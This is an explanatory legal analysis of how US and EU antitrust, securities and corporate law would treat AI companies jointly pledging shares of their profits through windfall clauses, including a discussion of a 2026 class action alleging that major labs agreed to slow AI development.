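# Antitrust, securities and corporate law limits on AI companies jointly deciding who receives their profits

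## What AI companies might agree to share, and which laws apply

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have begun to promise the public a share of what they earn from it. Most of these plans concern one company's own money. Researchers have also considered plans under which competing developers would make a joint commitment, so that no company gives while its rivals keep everything. In the United States, three bodies of law developed for other purposes apply to such plans. Antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on, securities law regulates the sale of investments, and corporate law governs how directors may use a company's money.

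In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed a fund through which citizens would share in the industry's growth. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the companies had not settled how their plans would work, how transparent they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries. How the law treats these plans depends heavily on those details and on whether rivals settle them together.

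### The windfall clause

A *windfall* here means profits so large that a company could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. A *windfall clause* is a binding promise, made before any windfall exists, to give away a set share of it. The EA Forum's *Windfall clause* entry credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues set it out in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues followed with a full University of Oxford report, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The timing is essential because a company with only a small chance of a windfall gives up little, in expectation, by promising part of it away. Once the profits are in sight, the same promise is expensive, and far fewer boards would make it.

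In the 2020 version, the company signs a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The amount the company owes each year depends on its profits before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

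The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the data annex to its April forecast, projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. A company that earned 2% of that would make about $2.526 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | The same slice in 2026 dollars | Rate | Owed on a profit of $2,526 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | first $126 billion | 0% | nothing |
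| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1,263 billion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,263 billion to $12,630 billion | 20% | $252.6 billion |
| above 10% | above $12,630 billion | 50% | nothing |

The total is $264 billion, a little over a tenth of the profit. Because the rates are marginal, the amount owed never jumps when profits enter a higher bracket, and even in the top bracket the company keeps half of each extra dollar before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues chose this design so that a signatory would always do better by earning more. They included the 1% bracket to get signatories used to making small payments before large ones fall due. They offered the schedule as a proof of concept and expected an ideal one to look quite different.

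Today's companies are far from owing a significant amount. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found one firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, with profits above the 0.1% line, and no firm in history above the 1% line. Technology companies can now reach the lower line. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $120 billion of pre-tax income for 2024, when 0.1% of world output was about $112 billion. It would have owed roughly $80 million, less than 0.1% of that income. To reach the 1% line in 2026, it would need more than ten times its 2024 income. The independent laboratories are further away. Pollard and Grantham-Philips put Anthropic's valuation earlier in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, so the whole company was worth less than one year's profit at the 1% line.

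The Alphabet case also shows that the schedule can count profits that don't meet the definition of a windfall. Most of Alphabet's 2024 income came from advertising and did not require a transformative advance in AI. The schedule counts all profits, whatever their source, because a contract needs a number that an accountant can check. At the 1% threshold the mismatch hardly matters, since no company has ever earned that much. A lower threshold would make payments more likely, but it would also start to capture profits from ordinary business success.

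### One promise, several promises, or a bargain between rivals

A windfall clause can come about in three ways, and the law treats them very differently.

In the simplest arrangement, one laboratory signs a contract with a charitable trust, without any competitor taking part. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), the fullest treatment of the clause under European Union competition law, concludes that such a contract falls outside the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements so long as the trust does not itself sell goods or services on a market. Corporate and securities law still apply, because directors are committing the company's money and investors may want to know about it.

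Several companies might also make similar promises independently. One might announce a pledge, and another might read the news and decide for its own reasons to match it. As a precedent for many firms giving alike, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the informal "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, whose members were leading American firms that gave 5% of pre-tax earnings to charity. The precedent is weaker than it looks because competition authorities worry about clubs of the main sellers in one market, not clubs of leading firms in general. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that collaboration among competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny, but they respond that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint social-responsibility efforts can add social value without harming competition. That is true of some efforts, but it does not settle whether a pact that fixes what share of profit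 each rival hands over would harm competition.

Rival laboratories might also promise one another that each will sign a windfall clause, an arrangement Hua and Belfield call an "agreement to agree". Competition law can apply even if the understanding is informal and unwritten. On their reading, a company can break the law as soon as it enters the understanding, even if the windfall never arrives.

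AI companies would still have reasons to want a joint agreement. Investors may prefer a company that keeps its whole windfall, so a company that signed alone could find it harder to raise money than its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes a clause that takes effect only if every competitor has signed. A company that signs then owes nothing unless all the others sign too, so it need only decide whether it would be better off if every company gave than if none did. But this condition creates a legal problem, because it writes each rival's participation into the contract, where a court can read it.

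The second reason in their model is safety. The model builds on an earlier one of a race to develop AI, in which each company can move faster by taking less care. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a company thinks losing the race would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. If the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, is smaller than *e*, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/*e*. With Δ at 0.2 and *e* at 0.8, that is 25%. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize to causes that the companies regard as *d* times as bad as disaster (a low *d* means they rather like the causes), enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). If the winner gives half and *d* is 0.2, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 25% to 45%.

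The effect depends on companies giving a lot, though. At the roughly one-tenth that the 2020 schedule would take from a company earning 2% of world output, the same calculation gives only about 27%. The mechanism would also be awkward to defend in court if companies adopted the clause jointly, because it works by shrinking the prize they compete for. Researchers worried about a reckless race will count this as the benefit, but a competition authority could cite the same passage as evidence of harm.

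### The three-lab pact

As a running example, suppose that labs A, B and C sell competing AI models. In the *three-lab pact*, they agree on a share of profits to give away, a trigger for giving it, and a list of recipients. Each term can be loose or tight.

In the loosest pact, each lab promises the others only that it will adopt a windfall clause, and then writes its own. In a tighter pact, the labs also agree on how much to give, perhaps by all three adopting the 2020 schedule or by setting a minimum that any lab may exceed. Payment need not be in cash. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss bonds that a non-profit holder could convert into shares once the company earned a windfall, and a cap on the dividends that any one share can receive, with the excess going to the public.

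The *trigger* could be each lab's own profits or the combined profits of all three. Either measure would have to include subsidiaries' profits, or a lab could book its earnings in a subsidiary that hadn't signed the agreement. The trigger could also be market value. Managers would struggle to lower that without angering shareholders, but a lab might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

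The *recipients* could be people who lose their jobs to automation, everyone on earth in equal shares, poorer countries first, or a list of named charities. The last term is *who decides* among them once there is money to distribute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elected decision-makers, a role for intergovernmental bodies, or a right for individuals to challenge the spending in court. They also suggest giving the companies some influence, to make signing attractive. That is a modest concession to a single company, but in a joint pact it could mean competitors meeting regularly to talk about money, which antitrust lawyers generally advise against.

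Two variants change the example more deeply. In the first, called *profit pooling*, the labs share profits with one another instead of with the public. Suppose A earns the $2,526 billion in the table while B and C earn nothing. Under the ordinary pact, $264 billion goes to outsiders. Under pooling, B and C might take $132 billion each. B then gains when A does well, so it has less reason to try to win A's customers.

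The second variant is a common fund that holds shares in all three labs and spends the returns on the public. The labs don't pay each other and may never have spoken, but they now have a shareholder in common. Hua and Belfield warn that such a fund could coordinate the companies it partly owns, for instance if its shares gave it a vote on each board. They think tightly defined powers, or a separate fund for each company, would deal with this risk.

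### Votes and economic rights

Whether the common fund could influence a company depends on the rights its shares carry. An ordinary share carries a vote, which stockholders use to elect directors and approve major steps such as a merger. It also carries *economic rights*, a claim on dividends and on whatever remains if someone buys the company or it winds up. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, allows a company's charter to separate the two by creating *non-voting shares*, which have economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one.

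Suppose lab A has 100 shares and gives the fund five non-voting ones. If A pays $100 billion in dividends, the fund receives $5 billion. Only the holders of the other 95 shares vote to elect A's directors.

Economic rights are also weaker than a windfall clause in one respect. A company that has signed a clause owes a debt once its profits cross the trigger, whereas a stockholder receives a dividend only if the directors declare one. A lab can lawfully reinvest all its profits for twenty years and pay its stockholders nothing. The fund would then depend on selling shares that had risen in price.

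### What the three bodies of law protect

Corporate law protects a company and its stockholders by imposing *fiduciary duties* on directors, who must act loyally and carefully for both. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that these duties allow a company to promise its profits away. A stockholder may sue over harm to their own rights, such as the loss of a vote, or may bring a "derivative" suit on the company's behalf, in which case any money recovered goes to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware lets stockholders enforce that balance only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The intended beneficiaries have no such claim,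 so a worker who lost a job to automation could not use corporate law to make a lab pay and would need rights under the windfall contract itself.

Securities law protects people who buy and sell investments, mainly by making sellers tell the truth about them. A *security* is a share, note or other investment interest whose offer and sale the law regulates. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register an offering of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission or qualify for an exemption. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 adds regular reporting by public companies and a broad ban on fraud. Neither statute requires an investment to be a good one, so a company may give away most of its future profits and still sell shares if it discloses this. The Commission can sue over violations, and the Justice Department can prosecute wilful ones. Someone who bought an unregistered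 security that should have been registered can generally demand the price back with interest, and investors who traded on a misleading statement can seek damages. Securities law matters for the three-lab pact when the labs tell their own investors about the promise and when the recipients get something that looks like an investment.

Antitrust law protects competition, and so protects the customers who gain from lower prices and better products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements in *restraint of trade*, which courts read to mean agreements that unreasonably limit competition. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission acts under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue as well. Private parties can also sue if the violation harmed their business or property, and those who win collect three times their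 loss plus legal fees. Their harm must come from reduced competition. A business that overpaid for AI services because A, B and C had stopped competing hard has the classic claim, while a charity whose only complaint is that it was left off the list of recipients would struggle to bring one.

The pact would violate antitrust law if it unreasonably restrained trade, even if every stockholder of all three labs approved it and every investor read it in full. The EU counterpart of section 1 is Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield explain that it applies to American and other foreign companies with customers in the EU and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Private claims can be larger. Hua and Belfield cite a British action against Mastercard that sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers. The parties later settled for £200 million.

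In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and its EU and US counterparts issued the *Joint Statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, which commits them to work together to protect competition in AI. In February 2026, the two US federal agencies asked for public comment on new guidance for collaborations among competitors, according to a response from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. Whatever that guidance allows, section 1 applies only where separate parties have agreed on something, so the labs' first defence would be that each acted alone.

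## When separate pledges become an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts treat these terms as a single requirement, usually called *agreement*, between two or more parties. A lab that acts alone cannot break section 1, however much its decision changes the market. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* lists the existence of an agreement among the principal issues in section 1 cases. A court that finds no agreement rejects the claim without considering whether the conduct did any harm.

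The parties must also be separate. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, so Alphabet and Google count as one party. Labs A, B and C are separate. If each signs a windfall clause with the same charitable trust, none of the three contracts is between competitors. The antitrust dispute would be about whether the labs also had an understanding with one another.

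### How courts infer an agreement

Rivals who conspire rarely write down their agreement, so courts often have to infer it from how they behaved. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked them to require cheaper cinemas, which showed films after his own, to charge at least 25 cents and stop showing the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied in several cities. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter, and each risked losing business if it imposed the terms alone. The Court held that it was enough that they knew "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and took part.

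*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) had the opposite outcome. The owner of a new cinema in suburban Baltimore asked the distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Downtown cinemas drew bigger audiences, so each distributor had good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. Watching competitors and acting as they do is called "conscious parallelism", and it is lawful by itself.

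The two results differed mostly because the distributors' incentives did. Imposing the Texas terms made sense for a distributor only if its rivals imposed them too, whereas refusing the Baltimore cinema made sense whatever its rivals did. Lawyers call evidence like that in the Texas case a "plus factor" because it adds to the evidence of parallel conduct. Other plus factors are a shared motive, private contacts between the companies, and an abrupt break with past practice.

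In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court decided what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case to claim that companies had an agreement. Subscribers had sued the regional telephone companies for allegedly agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right." The Court ordered the case dismissed. It held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that former monopolists had obvious reasons of their own to stay in their own territories. The rule matters in practice because a plaintiff who fails this test never gets to see the companies' internal emails.

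A suit that is allowed to proceed can still fail. In 2010 a federal appeals court allowed a suit over text-message prices to proceed against four mobile carriers, citing alleged meetings between them and a sudden move to the same pricing structure. The plaintiffs then obtained an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the price rises "colusive" (his spelling). In 2015 the same court still ruled for the carriers, reasoning that a company may raise its price in the hope that others will follow, as long as the companies have not agreed to this.

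### Invitations made in public

A company that invites its rivals to act together does not violate section 1 if none of them accepts, because the section does not cover attempts. The Federal Trade Commission can still challenge the invitation under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call with stock analysts, Valassis had described how it would stop competing with its only rival on price if the rival did the same. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the Commission's theory.

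When rivals do respond, the main issue is why. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to go first, since Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, had not done it. Delta announced a $15 fee within two weeks, and AirTran matched it a week later. Passengers sued. The sequence looked like an offer and an acceptance, but the airlines won, and an appeals court affirmed in 2018, largely because the evidence showed that Delta had its own reasons for the fee. It had just merged with Northwest, which already charged one.

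### The European concerted practice

European Union law reaches further because Article 101 covers *concerted practices* as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice in its 1972 dyestuffs judgment, *ICI v Commission*, as coordination in which companies have not reached an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 uses the same term.

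The contact between the companies can be slight. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court held that a single meeting between mobile operators could be enough. The Court also presumes that a company that learns a competitor's plans and stays in the market takes them into account, so staying silent is risky. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agents a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The Court held that a national court could presume that agents who knew of the message had joined in, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or otherwise rebutted the presumption.

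The law treats public statements more leniently. In its 1993 wood pulp judgment, the Court held that producers did not break the rules merely by announcing their prices to customers every quarter. It added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. But in 2016 the European Commission obtained commitments from 14 container shipping lines to change how they publicised planned price increases, because it suspected they were using the announcements to signal to one another.

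### The September 2026 class action

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The pending case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, concerns the pace of research, not giving, but the plaintiffs' theory of agreement could apply to either.

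The alleged coordination began in July, when employees of several labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief reported over 1,100 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes it as a case for slowing AI development, with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. According to Huamani, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly replied in agreement the same day.

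The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. As confirmation, the plaintiffs cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

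The plaintiffs also cite the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say Amodei's remark shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's shows intent. This is probably their weakest inference. Asking whether a future agreement would be lawful is not the same as making one, and companies would stop asking if courts treated such questions as admissions of guilt.

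The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will be harmed by paying for products that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but accept that any company may do so by itself, and they do not say that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs have more evidence of an agreement than the subscribers in *Twombly*, who had one executive's general remark about competing. In this case, one executive proposed joint action, three rivals welcomed it within a day, and a fifth executive confirmed private contacts. The incentives also resemble those in *Interstate Circuit*, since a lab that slows down alone may lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for stock-market investors, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on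 its own but will take the other pacing steps only if the whole industry does.

However, the same reading helps the defence, because if Anthropic was still waiting for the industry in October, it is harder to argue that the industry had reached a deal in September. The public replies also leave the content of the alleged deal unclear. Section 1 requires a commitment, and people can agree that a problem is serious without committing to do anything about it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment when the major labs "agree on something so critical", which is fair in ordinary English but does not show a commitment. Nobody has pointed to a stated pace, a start date or a model that any company promised to hold back. The several weeks of talks might have covered delays, which would support the plaintiffs, or only testing methods and security incidents,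 which would not help them much.

The companies can also point to their own reasons for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach had already forced OpenAI to pause training, and that Altman then said development might have to be paced. The four companies' motives also differ. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader, but it is less obvious why three rivals would accept it for commercial reasons. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it among the companies OpenAI had been working with.

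The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving damages even if the court finds an agreement. They sued six days after the essay, so they had little time to overpay. They would have to show which improvement was delayed and what it would have been worth to a subscriber. An injunction is easier to get because it requires only a threatened loss, and an agreement can violate section 1 before anyone carries it out.

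No ruling on the claim appears to have been reported by early December 2026, which is normal for a case of this age. The next important decision is probably whether the complaint passes the *Twombly* test, and a judge could reasonably rule either way. If it passes, the plaintiffs can request messages and meeting notes, which would show far more than the public posts do.

### Four ways for labs to pledge

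The same tests can be applied to giving. The risk is lowest when labs A and B each pledge 5% of profits without prompting or contact. That is parallel conduct, and each lab has an obvious reason for it that doesn't depend on the other. Giving can please staff, customers and politicians, and may please them more if rivals give nothing. The matching figure is weak evidence of an agreement, because 5% is a round number and either lab could have read about Anthropic's October pledge of 5% of its shares. Even if both adopted the detailed schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, they could have found it independently.

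Timing affects how convincing this explanation is. A lab can easily justify making an early promise alone, because it gives up little at that point. If A and B made their pledges in the same week, with huge profits already in sight, a court would wonder why either board gave up so much when its rival might keep everything. Exchanging drafts or listing the same obscure charities would sharply raise the risk that a court finds an agreement. The most damaging document might be a board minute recording that A will give because B has promised to.

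Suppose next that A announces its pledge and publicly urges B and C to match it. If they ignore the call, there is no agreement, though the Federal Trade Commission could still treat it as an improper invitation if it concerned something that rivals must decide separately. If they match the pledge, the dispute would resemble the baggage-fee case, and B and C would want records showing that they decided for their own reasons. A general appeal, such as "every AI company should share its gains", is fairly safe. The risk grows as the appeal becomes more specific and more clearly aimed at named rivals, especially if the labs have been talking privately. *Buist* matters most for this kind of pledge because, if public replies to a public essay are enough to get that complaint past dismissal, a lab that answers "we're in" to a rival's call for giving takes a greater risk than one that waits and publishes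 its own plan and reasons.

The risk is much higher when each lab makes its pledge conditional on the others'. A conditional pledge from A alone is only an invitation. Once B and C publish matching pledges, every condition is met and all the promises take effect, which is close to an exchange of promises even if the labs never meet. The nearest American precedent is *Toys "R" Us v. FTC*, which an appeals court decided in 2000. The retailer had persuaded toy makers to restrict their sales to warehouse clubs, and had passed assurances between them that each would hold back if its competitors did. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another through the retailer. A charitable trust could end up in the same position if it collects signatures from A, B and C separately but tells each that the clause is void until all have signed, because it would then be carrying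 the labs' assurances between them. The all-or-nothing clause that Bova and colleagues propose would work this way.

Some conditions on a pledge are safer than others. For example, a lab might promise a charity that it will match whatever its largest competitor gives. Shops make similar promises to match a rival's prices, and courts generally treat those as unilateral because the rival has promised nothing in return. A pledge that takes effect only if Congress requires the same of every company is not an offer to competitors, because the condition depends on Congress. Pledges become dangerous when they depend on each other, so that no lab has to pay until the others have bound themselves.

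The strongest evidence of an agreement is a single document signed by all three labs, because a court would not have to infer one. Calling the document a statement of principles, or adding a clause that says it is not legally binding, would not make it any less an agreement if the labs understood that each would follow it, because section 1 covers informal understandings.

European law would make more difference to the cases between independent pledges, which are lawful there too, and a signed pact, which is an agreement anywhere. If A privately told B and C what it planned to give before telling the public, and they listened, said nothing and carried on competing, that could be a concerted practice, provided that they would otherwise compete on the amount. Whether they would depends on the terms, as does the lawfulness of a pact that all three labs have openly signed.

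## Which terms of a joint giving agreement restrain competition

Once labs A, B and C have openly signed a pact, the dispute is about its terms, because section 1 forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. A pact can combine harmless terms with illegal ones, and US courts judge some kinds of terms far more leniently than others.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

The *per se rule* makes certain agreements illegal without proof of harm and regardless of justification, mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had agreed on the maximum fees they would charge patients with certain insurance plans, and argued that this kept medical costs down. The Supreme Court held the agreement illegal without deciding whether this was true, because the rule covers agreements on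 maximum prices as well as minimum prices. The Justice Department generally brings criminal charges only for per se violations.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then show that the restraint also helps competition, for example by making a product more attractive. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

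*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) went through all three steps. College athletes proved that colleges had jointly held down what athletes received. The colleges' association replied that fans like to watch amateurs. The athletes answered that fans would not mind if colleges paid for more things connected with education, such as graduate scholarships, and the Court upheld an order lifting the limits on those benefits. Few plaintiffs get that far, so the choice of rule often decides the case. The Court cited a count of 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, in which 809 plaintiffs lost because they had not shown a substantial harm.

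Courts sometimes use a shorter analysis, called the *quick look*, when someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an agreement would harm customers (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The court then presumes the harm, and the defendant has to justify the agreement straight away. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the NCAA had limited how many football games each college could put on television. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because a sports league has nothing to sell unless its teams agree on some rules. But the cap so plainly limited output that the NCAA had to justify it even without a detailed study of the market, which it failed to do.

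A limit on competition may also be an *ancillary restraint*, meaning that it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers built a store to share, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Such a promise between unconnected shops would divide a market and be illegal per se. But the appeals court applied the rule of reason, because the retailers might not have joined the project if each could take the other's customers. A restraint can lose this protection over time. Rishi Satia, an antitrust lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, warns that some restraints are defensible when a venture starts and later become "stale".

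Companies currently have no official guide to how the FTC and the Justice Department apply these rules to joint projects. The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described a replacement as still in progress in July. The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, which three leading AI labs would probably have exceeded.

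### The argument that joint giving is harmless

The labs' natural defence is that a pact to give money away does not fix prices, limit output or divide territories, and that the recipients are not the labs' customers. Each of these claims is true of some pacts and false of others. If they all hold, the pact restrains no market, and a court can dismiss the case at the first step. Hua and Belfield accept much of this defence when they write that the companies are "just agreeing to give away some of their revenue".

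A lab that gives away a fixed share of its *profit* has no immediate reason to change its prices. If it earns $100 million at a price of $20 and $90 million at $22, giving away a tenth leaves it with $90 million or $81 million, so $20 is still the better price. Giving away a share of *revenue* does give a lab a reason to charge more. If a subscription sells for $20 a month and costs the lab $16 to provide, giving away a tenth of revenue costs $2, half the margin, and raises the lab's break-even price from $16 to $17.78. If three labs adopt this term together, they all have the same reason to raise prices. A fixed donation on every sale would be worse, since it amounts to an agreed surcharge.

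The labs could not defend the agreement by showing that each still sets its own price. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers agreed only to stop selling on credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price fixing because credit is part of the price a shop pays.

Even giving away a share of profit can reduce output in the long run, because accounting profit includes the return that investors expect. If investors want 10% a year and the lab gives away 20% of its profit, a new data centre must earn 12.5% before the donation. The lab will cancel projects that would have earned 11%. A lab acting alone has the same incentive, but its rivals can build what it does not. If the agreement binds all three labs, there may be no rival left to build those projects.

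The claim that recipients are not customers is true of earthquake victims but not of schools. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Microsoft has a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and free tools for education, and that Google has committed $1 billion, including free access to Gemini for American high schools. These companies are also competing for schools that may later pay. If they agreed on how much free AI each would supply, they would be agreeing on a discount. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court similarly treated the financial aid that a group of universities had coordinated as part of the price of tuition.

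AI companies may compete on how much they give away, even if the recipients never buy anything from them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lets the board add another 2% of shares to the pledged 5% each time the company's value rises by another 50% above a baseline. After five rises, the fund could hold 15%. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported alongside Anthropic's pledge that Elon Musk had promised a share of SpaceX to every child in America. An agreement that fixed every company's gift at 5% would end this competition.

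It is uncertain whether antitrust law protects competition between labs over how much they give. If customers or engineers prefer a generous lab, generosity resembles a feature of the product or the job, and the law bars rivals from agreeing to stop competing on features. But a plaintiff would have to prove that people choose an AI model partly because of its maker's donations, and then estimate the value of donations that were never made. That looks very hard to do under the rule of reason, and a court has no obvious basis for excusing the plaintiff from that proof.

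### What Hua and Belfield and Felstead conclude

EU law draws a distinction similar to the American one. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if its content reveals enough harm to competition that the authorities need not examine its effects. Otherwise, the authorities must prove that it restricts competition "by effect". Hua and Belfield think an "agreement to agree" to a windfall clause is unlikely to restrict competition by object.

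Hua and Belfield also see a low risk under the second test. Their main worry is that a company might hold back sales or innovation to avoid triggering the clause. A company that triggered it would owe money, and the announcement of a windfall might also attract regulators or drive investors to competitors that had not signed. An authority would have to show that this effect was both appreciable and likely. Hua and Belfield expect the effect to be appreciable for any pact that includes the largest technology companies. Such a pact would not qualify for the EU's exemption for minor agreements, which ends at a combined market share of 10% for competitors.

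Proving that the effect was likely would be harder. In *European Night Services* (1998), an EU court rejected the European Commission's prediction that a joint venture to run night trains would reduce competition between its parent railways, because the Commission had no evidence. A prediction that labs will turn down profits to avoid giving part of them away could fail for the same reason. Hua and Belfield suggest making that prediction less plausible by using tiered rates, writing a duty to honour the clause into each company's articles, and publicising it as an achievement when a company triggers the clause. But their first recommendation is to avoid an agreement between competitors altogether.

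Hua and Belfield argue persuasively that the loose pact they analyse carries little risk. Labs also have less reason to fear losing investors when every leading lab has signed, since investors have fewer alternatives. But Hua and Belfield do not analyse a pact in which the labs also settle who receives the money, what investors may earn or what staff get, and the low risk of the loose pact is little evidence that those terms are low-risk too.

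Felstead applies US law to cooperation on safety and does not discuss giving. He sorts the antitrust risks into limits on output, price fixing, division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, such as testing one another's models or reporting incidents, under the rule of reason. Many antitrust specialists seem to agree. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey of its expert panel, most respondents opposed a special exemption for safety cooperation, and several thought existing principles could deal with such cooperation.

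Felstead gives the example of two labs that promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford to keep paying for safety research. He warns that a court could treat this as price fixing and condemn it per se, however good the intention. Labs that agreed to keep prices up to fund their donations would face the same risk.

### The pact, term by term

A *common list of recipients* is usually the safest term. If A, B and C all agree to fund malaria nets, a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition in any market for AI, so the case would end early under the rule of reason. The risk rises if the labs divide the list among themselves. If A donates its own model to schools in the eastern states, B to schools in the western states and C to universities, teachers will get used to the model they were given, and the labs will in effect have allocated future customers. A court could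 apply the per se rule if it saw the donations as a cover for allocating customers.

A *common percentage* of profit, paid to outsiders and not to one another, would probably also be judged under the rule of reason. If the percentage is a minimum, any lab can still give more than the others. An exact figure prevents this, and a maximum is hard to explain, since a lab that wants more money to reach the public has no reason to stop its rivals from giving more. A common percentage of revenue, rather than profit, calls for at least quick-look review, because its effect on prices is easy to predict. If the labs also agreed to add the cost to customers' bills, they would be fixing part of the price, which is illegal per se.

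A *common trigger* can discourage growth, and how strongly depends on its design. Suppose a lab owes 10% of its entire profit once that profit reaches $1 trillion. At $1 trillion it keeps $900 billion, and it must earn $1.111 trillion to keep as much as it did just below the trigger. It would do better to stay just under $1 trillion than to earn an amount between $1 trillion and $1.111 trillion. Marginal rates, like those in the 2020 schedule, avoid this drop in retained profit. A plaintiff who could point to such a drop would have a much better case on effects, though still probably under the rule of reason.

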